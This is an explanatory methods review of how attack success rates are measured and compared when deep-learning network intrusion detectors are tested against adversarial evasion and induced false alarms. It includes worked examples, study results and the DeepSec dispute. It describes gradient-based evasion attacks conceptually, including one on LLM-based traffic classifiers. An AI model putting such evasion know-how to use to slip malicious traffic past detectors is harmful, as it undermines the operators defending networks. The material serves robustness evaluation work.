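# Reporting and comparing attack success rates in robustness tests of deep-learning intrusion detectors

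## What is a learned intrusion detector, and what does it mean to attack one?

A network intrusion detection system is software that monitors traffic on a computer network and raises an alarm when some of it looks malicious. Older systems compare traffic with signatures, patterns that experts wrote down after earlier attacks. Signatures rarely cause false alarms, but they miss attacks that nobody has recorded yet (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*). A learned detector, or simply a detector, replaces the hand-written patterns with a model fitted to examples of traffic. In deep learning, the model is a neural network with several layers.

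A small, deliberately chosen change to the input can flip a learned model's output. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces demonstrations of this on spam filters back to 2004 and an effective method against neural networks to 2013. Researchers now test intrusion detectors in the same way. They alter inputs slightly and report an attack success rate, which is the share of a stated set of samples on which the attack produces the intended wrong verdict.

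### From packets to an alarm

Traffic travels in packets, small blocks of data whose headers name the sender, the receiver and the protocol. Early intrusion detection systems read the packets' contents. Many later systems do not, because encryption hides the contents and inspecting every packet takes a lot of computation (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021, *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*). Many detectors therefore work on flows, each of which summarizes the packets exchanged between two endpoints in one connection.

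The way packets are grouped into flows is partly a matter of convention, so two extraction programs can turn identical packets into different inputs for the model. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard for exporting flow data, describes the traditional grouping by five properties: source and destination address, source and destination port, and transport protocol. That grouping gives one flow per direction. CICFlowMeter, the program used to extract flows for the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*, a public collection of labelled traffic, merges the two directions and treats the first packet's direction as "forward". It normally ends a flow when the connection closes or, for protocols without a formal close, after a timeout that the user picks. It computes more than 80 statistics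 for each flow.

*What is the Problem Space?* (Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical installation. A router captures the packets and forwards them, an extractor computes the flows, the model scores each flow, and alarms appear on a console for a security operator to act on. One of the paper's example flows comes from a machine scanning its neighbours for open ports. It runs to port 22 of another machine, the usual port for remote login, and contains 6 packets (321 bytes) in one direction and 9 packets (451 bytes) in the other. Together with an invented duration of 2 seconds, these numbers form a feature vector, the list of numbers that the model receives as input.

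The entries still need a common scale. Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, observe that counts may stay within a small range while durations span several orders of magnitude, so they rescale each numerical feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Another common choice is min-max scaling, which Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*, write as (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum), with both extremes taken from the training data. The table applies min-max scaling to the example flow, using a minimum of 0 for every feature and invented maxima.

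| Feature | Raw value | Largest value in training | Scaled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (seconds) | 2 | 10 | 0.200 |
| Forward packets | 6 | 20 | 0.300 |
| Backward packets | 9 | 20 | 0.450 |
| Forward bytes | 321 | 1,000 | 0.321 |
| Backward bytes | 451 | 1,000 | 0.451 |

The model turns the scaled vector into a single number, the score. If the score is above the detection threshold, the detector raises an alarm. An attack on the detector is an attempt to move the score across that threshold by changing the input.

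### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

The meaning of the score depends on how the model learned. A classifier learns from flows labelled benign or malicious, and its score estimates how likely a new flow is to be malicious. For example, to create its 2018 dataset, the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity used 50 machines to run scheduled attacks on a mock organisation of 420 machines and 30 servers, then labelled the flows by matching the attack timetable against addresses, ports and protocols.

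In *Kitsune*, Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) describe three drawbacks of training a classifier on labelled traffic: labelling is slow and expensive, normal traffic differs from one network to the next, and the classifier learns only the classes of attack in its training set. They propose an anomaly detector instead, which learns from benign traffic alone.

The usual model for this purpose is an autoencoder, a neural network trained to rebuild its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. After training on benign traffic, it rebuilds similar traffic well and, ideally, other traffic poorly. The score is the reconstruction error. Mirsky and colleagues use the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt vectors. Suppose the autoencoder returns (0.100, 0.300, 0.250, 0.121, 0.451) for the flow in the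 table. The differences are 0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. Their squares add up to 0.09, the average over five features is 0.018, and the square root is about 0.134. This is above a detection threshold of 0.1, so the detector raises an alarm.

The error measures how much a flow differs from ordinary traffic, whether or not the flow is malicious. An attack that resembles ordinary traffic therefore gets a low error, and a harmless but unusual flow gets a high one. Consistent with this, Ennaji and colleagues report more false alarms for anomaly-based systems than for signature-based ones.

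Training also does not supply an obvious detection threshold. Mirsky and colleagues take the largest error recorded during training and multiply it by a factor of at least 1, so one badly reconstructed training sample can determine the threshold for all later traffic. Soltani and colleagues use the 95th percentile of the errors on a validation set. If that set were purely benign and later traffic resembled it, about one benign flow in twenty would raise an alarm. A percentile rule can also fix the share of flagged samples in advance. In *Collaborative Zone-Adaptive Zero-Day Intrusion Detection for IoBT* (2026), a study of detectors for networked military devices, the rule flagged 18,735 of 374,695 samples, which is the preset 5%.

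The two kinds of detector can also work in sequence. In Soltani and colleagues' design, a group of classifiers examines each flow first, and an autoencoder then checks only the flows that the classifiers label benign. A malicious flow has to get past both models to evade the system, so a success rate measured on the classifiers alone could overstate how often the whole system fails.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

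*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a machine learning system produce a wrong output. In the most common formal version, the altered input must also lie within a set distance of the original. The difference between the two inputs is the perturbation, and the largest perturbation allowed is the perturbation budget.

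Carlini and colleagues ask every evaluation to state a threat model, that is, its assumptions about the adversary's goal, knowledge and capability. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, since somebody can always imagine an adversary strong enough to win.

Attacks on a detector have two main goals. In an evasion, an attacker alters a malicious sample that the detector caught, and the altered version passes as benign. (NIST uses "evasion" more broadly, for any attack that alters inputs to a finished model.) In an induced false alarm, the attacker alters a benign sample, and the altered version raises an alarm. An evasion leaves an intrusion unnoticed, while a stream of false alarms takes up the operators' time and makes the detector less reliable.

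Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the attack with full access to the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no such access but may be able to submit inputs and observe the verdicts. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge and might know, for example, which features the detector uses but not the model's parameters.

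An attacker without access to the target model can use a transfer attack, which computes adversarial examples on another model and replays them against the target. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) used eight attacks, with one neural network as the stand-in, and evaluated fifteen detection models. The average success rate was 0.41. It fell to 0.03 for a combination of models whose training had included adversarial examples. That is a large improvement against replayed examples, but it doesn't show how well the combination would resist an attack computed directly on it.

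Researchers disagree somewhat about which level of attacker knowledge is worth testing. Apruzzese and colleagues object that white-box studies assume knowledge real attackers almost never have, because the detector is among the best-protected parts of a network and anyone who controls it has already won. Carlini and colleagues reply, in effect, that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret, and that withstanding white-box attacks implies withstanding black-box ones but not the reverse. Both positions seem right about different things, since a white-box success rate is informative about the model's worst case but is a poor forecast of how often intruders will get through.

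Capability covers what the attacker may change and by how much. Many studies use feature-space attacks, which edit the feature vector directly and leave the underlying traffic alone. Apruzzese and colleagues make the description of an attacker more specific to detectors by asking about five items:

- access to the training data
- knowledge of the feature set
- knowledge of the trained model
- feedback from the detector's output
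- whether the attacker manipulates traffic or features

A threat model can also vary within one paper. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) attacks neural networks with full access to them, but it attacks a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, through a surrogate model trained on similar data. It makes all changes in scaled feature space. If the success rate is lower on the forest, the rates alone can't show whether the forest is more robust or the attacker was weaker.

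### Five attacks and four norms

A few attack algorithms recur in this literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving the features by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the model's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this kind of step and brings the result back within the perturbation budget after each one. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) finds the features that most influence the output and changes them one after another. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the verdict. The elastic net attack adds a penalty on the sum of the changes to that search.

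A "small" perturbation is usually defined by a norm, which measures the perturbation's size. Suppose an attack changes the scaled example flow by (0.2, 0, −0.1, 0.2, 0). In the original units, the connection lasts 2 seconds longer, returns 2 fewer packets and sends 200 more bytes.

| Norm | What it measures | Value for this perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of features changed | 3 |
| L1 | Sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5 |
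| L2 | Straight-line distance | √(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04) = 0.3 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | 0.2 |

A budget of 0.25 would allow this perturbation under L∞ but not under L1 or L2. The size of the perturbation also depends on how the features are scaled. On the raw numbers, the L2 norm of the same change is about 200, almost all of it from the byte count. A budget is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also states the norm and the scaling.

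### Why traffic differs from images

An adversarial image is one that a person still recognises correctly but the model misclassifies. Keeping the norm of the change small is a way to keep the change invisible, and anyone who doubts that a norm budget is reasonable can look at the images.

Clements and colleagues concede that the image definition fails for network traffic, since observing traffic bit by bit is rarely practical. They propose using the distance between feature vectors instead, and suggest that L0 may be the most suitable norm because a small L0 distance means that few features were altered. Researchers can compute this distance, but it isn't based on human judgement as it is for images, because people don't look at feature vectors.

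A change to a flow is acceptable if real traffic could produce it and the attack still works, and a norm measures neither condition. Adding 0.015 to the second feature of the example flow is a tiny change under any norm that adds up or compares magnitudes, yet it produces a connection with 6.3 forward packets, which cannot exist. A much larger change to the duration might leave the port scan working as before. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about malware, where the altered program must keep its malicious behaviour but need not stay close to the original. For network traffic, NIST likewise requires adversarial examples to respect the constraints of the application and of the features.

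An attack success rate depends on conditions that the number alone doesn't show. If one paper reports 100% and another 40%, the first may have computed its attack with full access to the model and no limit on the size of the changes, while the second replayed examples from another model under a tight L∞ budget. The detector in the first paper could easily be the more robust of the two, but it could also be far worse. Comparing the two rates requires knowing at least how much access each attacker had to the model, how the adversarial examples were produced, and how large the changes could be.

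## When does an attack count as a success?

An attack success rate is the number of wrong verdicts that the experimenter counts as successes, divided by the number of samples on which a success was possible. The definitions of both numbers vary across papers on intrusion detectors. The rate also depends on the detection threshold, which determines which samples the detector classifies correctly before any attack.

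### Missed attacks and false alarms

Evasions affect malicious traffic and induced false alarms affect benign traffic, and the two errors have different consequences for the operator. Carlini and colleagues point out that in malware detection, defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. Those defenders can't learn how often that happens from a success rate that pools both kinds of error.

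An attack's success rate can differ widely between flows the detector originally called attacks and those it called normal, and a pooled rate does not show this. *Extending XReason* (Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar, 2025) reports an attack on a tree-based detector using CICIDS-2017, a public collection of labelled traffic. The attack changed the verdict on 2,821 of 8,853 test flows, or 31.86%. It flipped 66.84% of the flows that the detector had called attacks, but only 13.41% of those it had called normal. The pooled rate is an average of these two rates, weighted by the number of flows in each group. If the detector had originally called only 5% of the flows attacks, the same two rates would have given a pooled rate of about 16%.

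Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, report false alarms and missed attacks separately. Their detectors monitor the Controller Area Network (CAN), which connects the electronic control units inside a car. Messages on this network, called frames, carry up to eight bytes of data. The frames come from ROAD, a public dataset of about 3.5 hours of traffic from a real vehicle, including several kinds of attack. The five detectors are a decision tree, a random forest, extra trees (a more heavily randomised forest), XGBoost (which adds up many small trees) and a neural network with four hidden layers. Each classifies every frame on its own, using only the data bytes.

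The attacks were FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, which is nearly the same as PGD but starts from the original input instead of a random point near it. Each could change only the data bytes, by at most 1 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. Hossain and Moriano computed the altered frames on a neural network and replayed them against the tree-based models. They then calculated two success rates:

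- **False alarms:** altered benign frames that raise an alarm / all altered benign frames
- **Missed attacks:** altered malicious frames that pass as benign / all altered malicious frames

The table shows results for the "reverse light on" attack with a budget of 5 per byte. "Clean" means before any alteration, and the clean rates follow from the paper's error counts.

| Model | Missed, clean | Missed, FGSM | Missed, PGD | False alarms, clean | False alarms, PGD |
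|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.8% | 1.8% | 95.0% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Random forest | 1.7% | 1.7% | 92.7% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Extra trees | 1.8% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| XGBoost | 2.1% | 2.1% | 93.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Neural network | 11.0% | 11.0% | 45.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

PGD made every model miss a large share of the malicious frames, but false alarm rates stayed low, at no more than 1.8% under any attack type in the study. Averaging the miss rate and the false alarm rate would not describe either one accurately.

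Benign frames outnumber malicious ones by about 32 to 1 in this part of the data, so even a low false-alarm rate can mean many false alarms. Under FGSM, the decision tree raised false alarms on 0.6% of the benign frames (2,025 frames) and missed 1.8% of the malicious ones (273 frames). Reporting the counts along with the rates is therefore useful.

### Wrong label or no alarm?

Success is also ambiguous when a detector names the type of attack. Suppose a detector correctly labels 100 flows as denial of service, an attempt to overwhelm a machine with traffic. After an attack on the detector, it labels 30 of them as benign, 50 as port scans, and 20 correctly. The success rate is 80% if any wrong label counts, but 30% if only a benign label does. For the 50 flows labeled as port scans, the operator still gets an alarm, but it could lead to the wrong response.

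Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, use the stricter definition. They test some detectors that only separate benign from malicious traffic and others that distinguish benign traffic from 14 types of attack. Against the second kind, the attacker tries to get traffic labelled "benign". On unaltered traffic, one of their detectors mistakes almost all flows of one distributed denial-of-service attack for those of another. They consider this error less critical because both attacks belong to the same category.

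Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, counts any wrong label as a success. Li tests large language models that read a description of a flow and name its class. The main success rate covers all classes, including benign traffic, and a second, "Evasion ASR", covers only the attack classes. On the HIKARI-2021 dataset, the success rate averaged over the models is 0.31 for all classes and 0.57 for the attack classes.

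Even the second rate counts an attack as a success when the model relabels a denial-of-service flow as a probe, so it isn't an evasion rate in the sense used here. Li also treats any answer that matches none of the permitted labels as a misclassification. In practice, the effect of such an answer depends on how the surrounding software handles it. A table of the labels before and after the attack would let readers calculate whichever rate they need.

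### A share of which samples?

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 malicious flows. The detector catches 950 of them and misses 50. An attack then makes 760 of the 950 pass as benign. At least three success rates are possible:

- **Share of the detected flows:** 760 / 950 = 80%
- **Share of all malicious flows:** 760 / 1,000 = 76%
- **Miss rate after the attack:** (760 + 50) / 1,000 = 81%, assuming that the 50 flows already missed stay missed

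If *d* is the share of flows detected before the attack and *a* is the share of those detected flows that the attack flips, the three rates are *a*, *d* × *a* and 1 − *d* × (1 − *a*). They are close here because the detector caught most of the flows before the attack. If it had caught 500 of the 1,000 flows and the attack had flipped 400 of them, the rates would have been 80%, 40% and 90%.

Researchers use all three conventions. Li divides the number of successes by the number of samples the model classified correctly before the attack. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras divide by all 50,000 malicious flows they tried to disguise.

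Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, report the false negative rate after the attack, which is the share of malicious traffic the detector misses. Hossain and Moriano do the same for malicious frames. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) reports the complement, the share of malicious traffic that the detector still catches. Jemaa and colleagues count any change of verdict as a success, so an attack that removed a false alarm on a normal flow would count even though it corrected the detector's mistake.

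| Convention | Result in the example | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped / detected before the attack | 80% | Li (counting errors in all classes) |
| Successes / all malicious flows attempted | 76% | Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras |
| Missed after the attack / all malicious flows | 81% | Zhang, Zhang and colleagues; Hossain and Moriano |
| Detected after the attack / all malicious flows | 19% | *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* |

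The miss rate only slightly overstates an attack's success when the detector makes almost no errors on clean data. The detector that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attacked was 99.78% accurate on a test set in which 38% of the flows were malicious. Even if all its errors had been malicious flows that it missed, its miss rate would have been only about 0.6%. Their strongest attack raised the miss rate to around 90%, so the attack caused nearly all of those misses.

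In the CAN study, the same convention is sometimes badly misleading. In the table above, the FGSM column for missed frames is the same as the clean column. For the neural network, FGSM has a "success rate" of 11%, but the network missed 1,665 frames under attack and 1,674 without it. The attack left it slightly better off. (This also shows that flows already missed don't always stay missed.)

A more extreme case is the attack that falsifies the engine's coolant temperature. Hossain and Moriano report a success rate of 1.0 against the neural network and describe it as a complete failure to detect the altered frames. But the network had already missed all 88 malicious frames of this type before any alteration, so the attack could not have made detection worse. They also calculated the rate from only 6 altered frames.

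Dividing by the number of samples detected before the attack removes this problem. Assuming that frames missed before the attack were also missed after it, PGD made the neural network miss about 39% of the "reverse light on" frames it had detected, and made extra trees miss about 49% of theirs. The published miss rates, 45.5% and 50.3%, understate this difference.

Counting only the flows detected before the attack makes success rates hard to compare across detectors, because each detector has a different denominator. Suppose a second detector catches only 400 of the 1,000 flows in the example, and the attack flips 240 of them. Its success rate is 60%, compared with 80% for the first detector, so it looks more robust. Yet it catches only 160 flows under attack, while the first still catches 190. The share of detected flows that are flipped is the better measure of what the attack changed,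 but the miss rate better measures how much malicious traffic the operator's detector fails to catch. If a paper reports the number of malicious samples, the number detected before the attack and the number of those flipped, readers can calculate the success rate as a share of all malicious samples or of detected ones. To calculate the exact miss rate, they also need the number missed after the attack.

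The denominator also depends on how a study treats altered samples that break the experiment's rules, for instance by having values that no real traffic could have. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras count them as failed attempts. Hossain and Moriano discard them, which for one type of attack left no altered malicious frames and so no missed-attack rate to report. If 400 of 1,000 attempts produce invalid samples and 300 of the other 600 succeed, the success rate is 30% under the first rule and 50% under the second.

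### The effect of the detection threshold

Write *s*(*x*) for the score of a sample *x*, *x′* for the altered sample, and *t* for the detection threshold. The evasion rate, as a share of the detected samples, is then:

**evasion rate at *t*** = (malicious samples with *s*(*x*) > *t* and *s*(*x′*) ≤ *t*) / (malicious samples with *s*(*x*) > *t*)

For induced false alarms, the inequalities are reversed and the count covers benign samples. The detection threshold appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so moving it changes the rate even if the model and the altered samples stay the same.

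*Improving the Reliability of Anomaly Detection for Encrypted OPC UA Traffic* (2026), a study of detectors for industrial networks, describes the trade-off in raising the detection threshold. The detector raises one fewer false alarm for each benign score the threshold rises past, but it also misses one more attack for each attack score.

The detection threshold *t* also changes how far an attack has to move each sample. In the simplest case, a linear detector, the score *s*(*x*) is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The smallest L2 change that brings a malicious sample down to the threshold is (*s*(*x*) − *t*) / ‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the L2 norm of the weights. If ‖*w*‖ is 2 and the sample scores 0.9, the distance is 0.2 for a threshold of 0.5 and 0.05 for a threshold of 0.8.

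A neural network has no such simple formula, but the effect has the same direction. Every input that counts as benign at a threshold of 0.5 also counts as benign at 0.8, so raising the threshold can't increase the distance from a malicious input to the nearest input classified as benign. The distance needed to induce a false alarm grows or stays the same.

In this example, a detector scores 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious flows. Of the benign flows, 950 score below 0.5, 40 between 0.5 and 0.7, and 10 above 0.7. Of the malicious flows, 100 score 0.40, 200 score 0.60, 300 score 0.75 and 400 score 0.95. An attack lowers every malicious score by 0.15.

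| | Detection threshold 0.5 | Detection threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, clean | 50 (5%) | 10 (1%) |
| Missed attacks, clean | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| Detected before the attack | 900 | 700 |
| Flipped by the attack | 200 | 300 |
| Evasion rate among detected flows | 22% | 43% |
| Missed after the attack | 300 (30%) | 600 (60%) |

The same model and attack produce an evasion rate of 22% or 43%. Raising the detection threshold does not always increase the rate further. At a threshold of 0.78, the detector catches only the 400 flows that score 0.95. The attack lowers their scores to 0.80, which still triggers an alarm, so the evasion rate is 0%. A paper that reported only this number would make the detector look perfectly robust, although it misses 60% of the malicious flows without any attack.

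A very low detection threshold can make a detector look robust, because a detector that raises an alarm on everything can't be evaded. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) guards against this by testing 15,000 altered malicious flows together with 15,000 untouched benign ones at every attack strength. One of its detectors, a fine-tuned language model, kept catching most of the altered flows with a false alarm rate of 0.8%, so its resistance didn't come from flagging everything. On unaltered traffic from a different network, the same model caught 87% of the attacks but also raised alarms on 78% of the benign flows, which a test using only malicious flows would have missed.

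By contrast, *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* leaves out false positives as irrelevant, on the grounds that the attacker doesn't alter benign traffic. The attack can't change the false alarm rate in such an experiment, but readers still need that rate because it shows how often the operator must deal with false alarms to get the detections that survive the attack.

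Clean error rates also affect how to read the CAN results. Hossain and Moriano conclude that the neural network resists induced false alarms better than the tree-based models. On the clean test set, however, it also raised the fewest false alarms (384, compared with 941 for the decision tree) and missed the most malicious frames (3,781, compared with 1,668). It may have produced fewer false alarms under attack only because it flags fewer frames in general. Testing this would require adjusting the detection thresholds until all the models had the same clean false alarm rate, then repeating the attacks.

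Overall accuracy on clean data, which Carlini and colleagues ask every evaluation to report, can hide a high miss rate. The neural network in the CAN study missed a quarter of the malicious frames in the clean test set but was still about 99.1% accurate, because only 3.2% of all frames were malicious. Evaluations therefore need to report the false alarm rate and the miss rate separately.

### Choosing the detection threshold in advance

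An experimenter who chooses the detection threshold after seeing the attack results can pick one that makes the results look better. Fixing the threshold beforehand is better, using clean data kept out of both training and the final test. One option is to set it at the highest score among benign validation samples, much as Kitsune starts from the largest error in training.

*Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), which examines detectors that use records of activity inside a computer, shows that setting the threshold at the highest benign validation score makes the false alarm rate depend on the amount of validation data. If the validation and test scores come from the same distribution and there are no ties, a new benign sample's score exceeds all *N* validation scores with probability 1 / (*N* + 1), because each of the *N* + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest. The expected number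 of false alarms among 10,000 benign test samples is then 10 with 999 validation samples and 100 with 99 validation samples. In one experiment, using only part of a day's validation data raised the median number of false positives from 2 to 464, although the model and its test scores were unchanged.

Choosing a target false alarm rate avoids this dependence, at least when there are enough benign data to estimate the rate. *NOS-Gate* (2026), a study of a detector for home internet gateways, uses two targets, 1% and 0.1%. It sets the detection thresholds on an initial stretch of traffic, freezes them, and reports the false alarm rates achieved on later traffic. Each rate is calculated from about 3.69 million benign observations. With only 1,000 observations, a 0.1% target would mean one expected false alarm, too few to check whether the detector meets the target.

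Reporting results at several such operating points shows whether a conclusion holds at more than one of them. Each point needs its own clean false alarm rate, clean miss rate and success rates in both directions. Some attacks also need a fresh run for each point. An attack that stops as soon as the score falls below 0.7 may leave a flow at 0.69. Rescoring that flow at a detection threshold of 0.5 would count a failure, even if the attack could easily have lowered the score below 0.5.

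## Which traffic samples should every attack be run on, and how many are enough?

Two attacks can have different success rates just because they ran on different flows, even with the same detection threshold and definition of success. Some flows are much easier to disguise than others. A fair comparison therefore runs every attack on the same set of samples, chosen before any attack runs. The set also has to be large enough, which is harder to judge for traffic than for images because a single intrusion can produce hundreds of nearly identical flows.

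### Easy, hard and already-fooled samples

In the earlier example, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 caught 900 malicious flows: 200 with a score of 0.60, 300 with 0.75 and 400 with 0.95. An attack that lowered every score by 0.15 got only the 200 flows at 0.60 past the detector. Its success rate can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on which of the 900 flows the experimenter selects.

| Flows selected | Flipped / attacked | Success rate |
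|---|---|---|
| All detected flows | 200 / 900 | 22% |
| Flows scoring below 0.8 | 200 / 500 | 40% |
| Flows scoring above 0.7 | 0 / 700 | 0% |
| Flows that a weaker attack has already flipped | 200 / 200 | 100% |

An experimenter can skew the selection by accident. Keeping only the flows that the detector classifies with high confidence selects samples that are hard to attack. Dropping the flows on which an attack crashed or timed out may leave the easy ones.

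An evaluation should state the population it samples from (for example, all malicious flows in the test data), draw flows at random, and publish an identifier for each one. A crash or timeout then counts as a failed attempt. If one attack is too slow for the full set, it can run on a random subset, as long as the comparison uses the other attacks' results on that same subset. Clements and colleagues' test of four attacks on Kitsune used two sample sets, so it matters which set each result came from.

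The fixed set for comparing detectors should include the flows that some of them miss. Readers can then calculate any of the rates discussed earlier, or restrict the comparison to the flows that every detector caught. That restriction puts the detectors on an equal footing, but it leaves out the flows hardest to detect.

### The DeepSec dispute

A 2019 dispute about image classifiers shows how much damage a changing sample set can do. In *DEEPSEC*, Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) presented a platform for comparing 16 attacks and 13 defences on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They rightly began by selecting clean images at random and saving them, but they tested the defences only on the altered images that had fooled an undefended model.

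Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, described two related attacks whose success rates were calculated on different sets of images. LLC takes one step towards the class the model considers least likely, and ILLC repeats that step. Against one defended model, LLC had a success rate of 39% and ILLC only 16.3%, although earlier work had found ILLC to be much stronger. LLC's rate came from only 134 of the 1,000 images, because the attack had failed on the other 866 when it was computed on the undefended model. ILLC had fooled the undefended model every time, so its rate came from all 1,000.

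In an unfinished draft of the critique, Carlini points out that nobody reported how the defended model handled those 866 images. About 52 of LLC's 134 images (39%) fooled it. If none of the other 866 would have, LLC's rate on the full set was 5.2%, about a third of ILLC's. If all of them would have, it was 91.8%. The low figure is more plausible, since the 866 images had already failed to fool a model with no defence, but the published numbers aren't enough to determine the actual rate. The 39% measures only how often an image that fools one model also fools another.

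Carlini also ran DeepSec's own FGSM code 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Ling and colleagues had published a single figure, 30.4%, with no measure of spread. If two attacks each vary this much, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 9.6 points, so a gap of 15 points could easily be due to chance.

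This much variation is odd, because the FGSM formula has no random step, and drawing 1,000 new, independent images for every run would give a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. Something else must have changed between runs, but Carlini does not identify it.

Several of the other criticisms concern what the experiments measured:

- **Replayed attacks:** DeepSec described its tests as white-box, but it computed the attacks on undefended models and replayed them against the defended ones. Carlini accepts the results only as evidence about transfer attacks.
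- **Faulty code:** Carlini's version of FGSM fooled 66% of images on the model where DeepSec reported 30.4%. For JSMA, an existing public implementation reached 95%, compared with DeepSec's 76%.
- **Weakened defence:** DeepSec trained one defence for 20 passes through the data instead of the 83 it needed, on a smaller model than its inventors recommended.
- **Impossible trend:** One attack on MNIST did worse with a larger perturbation budget, although an attacker who is allowed more can always make the smaller change.

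DeepSec also ranked defences by their average result over all the attacks, including attacks built for different norms. On CIFAR-10, this put a weak form of adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) in first place, ahead of a version that earlier tests had found stronger. Suppose one defence stops three attacks completely and never stops a fourth, while another stops each of the four 60% of the time. The first defence has the higher average, 75% compared with 60%, but an attacker who picks the fourth attack always beats it.

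The draft critique includes another objection that the final version omits. When DeepSec tested methods for detecting adversarial images, it adjusted their settings separately for each attack instead of fixing them in advance. The false positive rates still ranged from 1.5% to 9.0%, so the detection rates weren't comparable.

Ling and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC*, an entry in a directory of open-source software, lists the last code change as 21 May 2019, four days after Carlini posted the critique. A note with the code says it was reconstructed to make it more readable and adaptable, but does not mention the alleged errors. The project page, Zhejiang University's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, invites bug reports but does not mention the critique.

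Later benchmarks agreed with Carlini. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) repeats the objections about replayed attacks, faulty code and averages, and avoids faulty code by using the code and trained models that the defences' inventors had released. *AttackBench* (2024) also cites DeepSec's implementation flaws, and runs all its attacks in one consistent setup. The objection about the 134 images would hold even if every attack had worked perfectly, because two rates with such different denominators are not comparable.

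### How precise is a success rate?

A success rate measured on a random sample estimates the rate in the population from which the sample came. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples.

The simplest method takes the observed rate *p* and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of samples. It breaks down at the extremes. With no successes, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the experimenter had proved that the attack never works. The Wilson interval avoids this:

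**Wilson interval** = [*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 40 successes in 1,000 attempts, the interval runs from about 3.0% to 5.4%. For no successes in 1,000, the upper limit is about 0.4%. (A one-sided 95% limit is slightly lower, about 0.3%, which is close to the common shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of attempts.)

| Independent flows attacked | No successes | 4% successes | 50% successes |
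|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0–3.7% | 1.6–9.8% | 40–60% |
| 1,000 | 0–0.4% | 3.0–5.4% | 47–53% |
| 10,000 | 0–0.04% | 3.6–4.4% | 49–51% |

The number of flows needed depends on the claim. A hundred flows can be enough to show that an attack usually works, but not that it almost never works. Making the confidence interval ten times narrower takes about a hundred times as many flows. DeepSec's figure of 39%, from 134 images, has a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 47%. That interval accounts for random sampling error, but not for the bias from selecting images that had already fooled another model.

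### Comparing two attacks on the same flows

Running both attacks on the same flows also makes the comparison more precise. For example, attack A might succeed on 620 of 1,000 flows and attack B on 600 of the same flows.

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 570 | 50 |
| **A fails** | 30 | 350 |

McNemar's test uses only the 80 flows on which the attacks have different outcomes, because the other 920 don't help show which attack is better. If the attacks were equally good, each of the 80 flows would be as likely to favour A as B. The test statistic is (50 − 30) / √(50 + 30), or about 2.2. Values beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so this is evidence that A is better.

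If the experimenter had treated the two results as coming from separate sets of 1,000 flows, the statistic would have been only about 0.9, with an interval from about −2.3 to 6.3 percentage points. The difference of 2 points would have looked like noise. The paired interval is about 0.3 to 3.7 points. Without pairing, each attack would have needed about 6,000 flows to reach the same statistic as the paired test.

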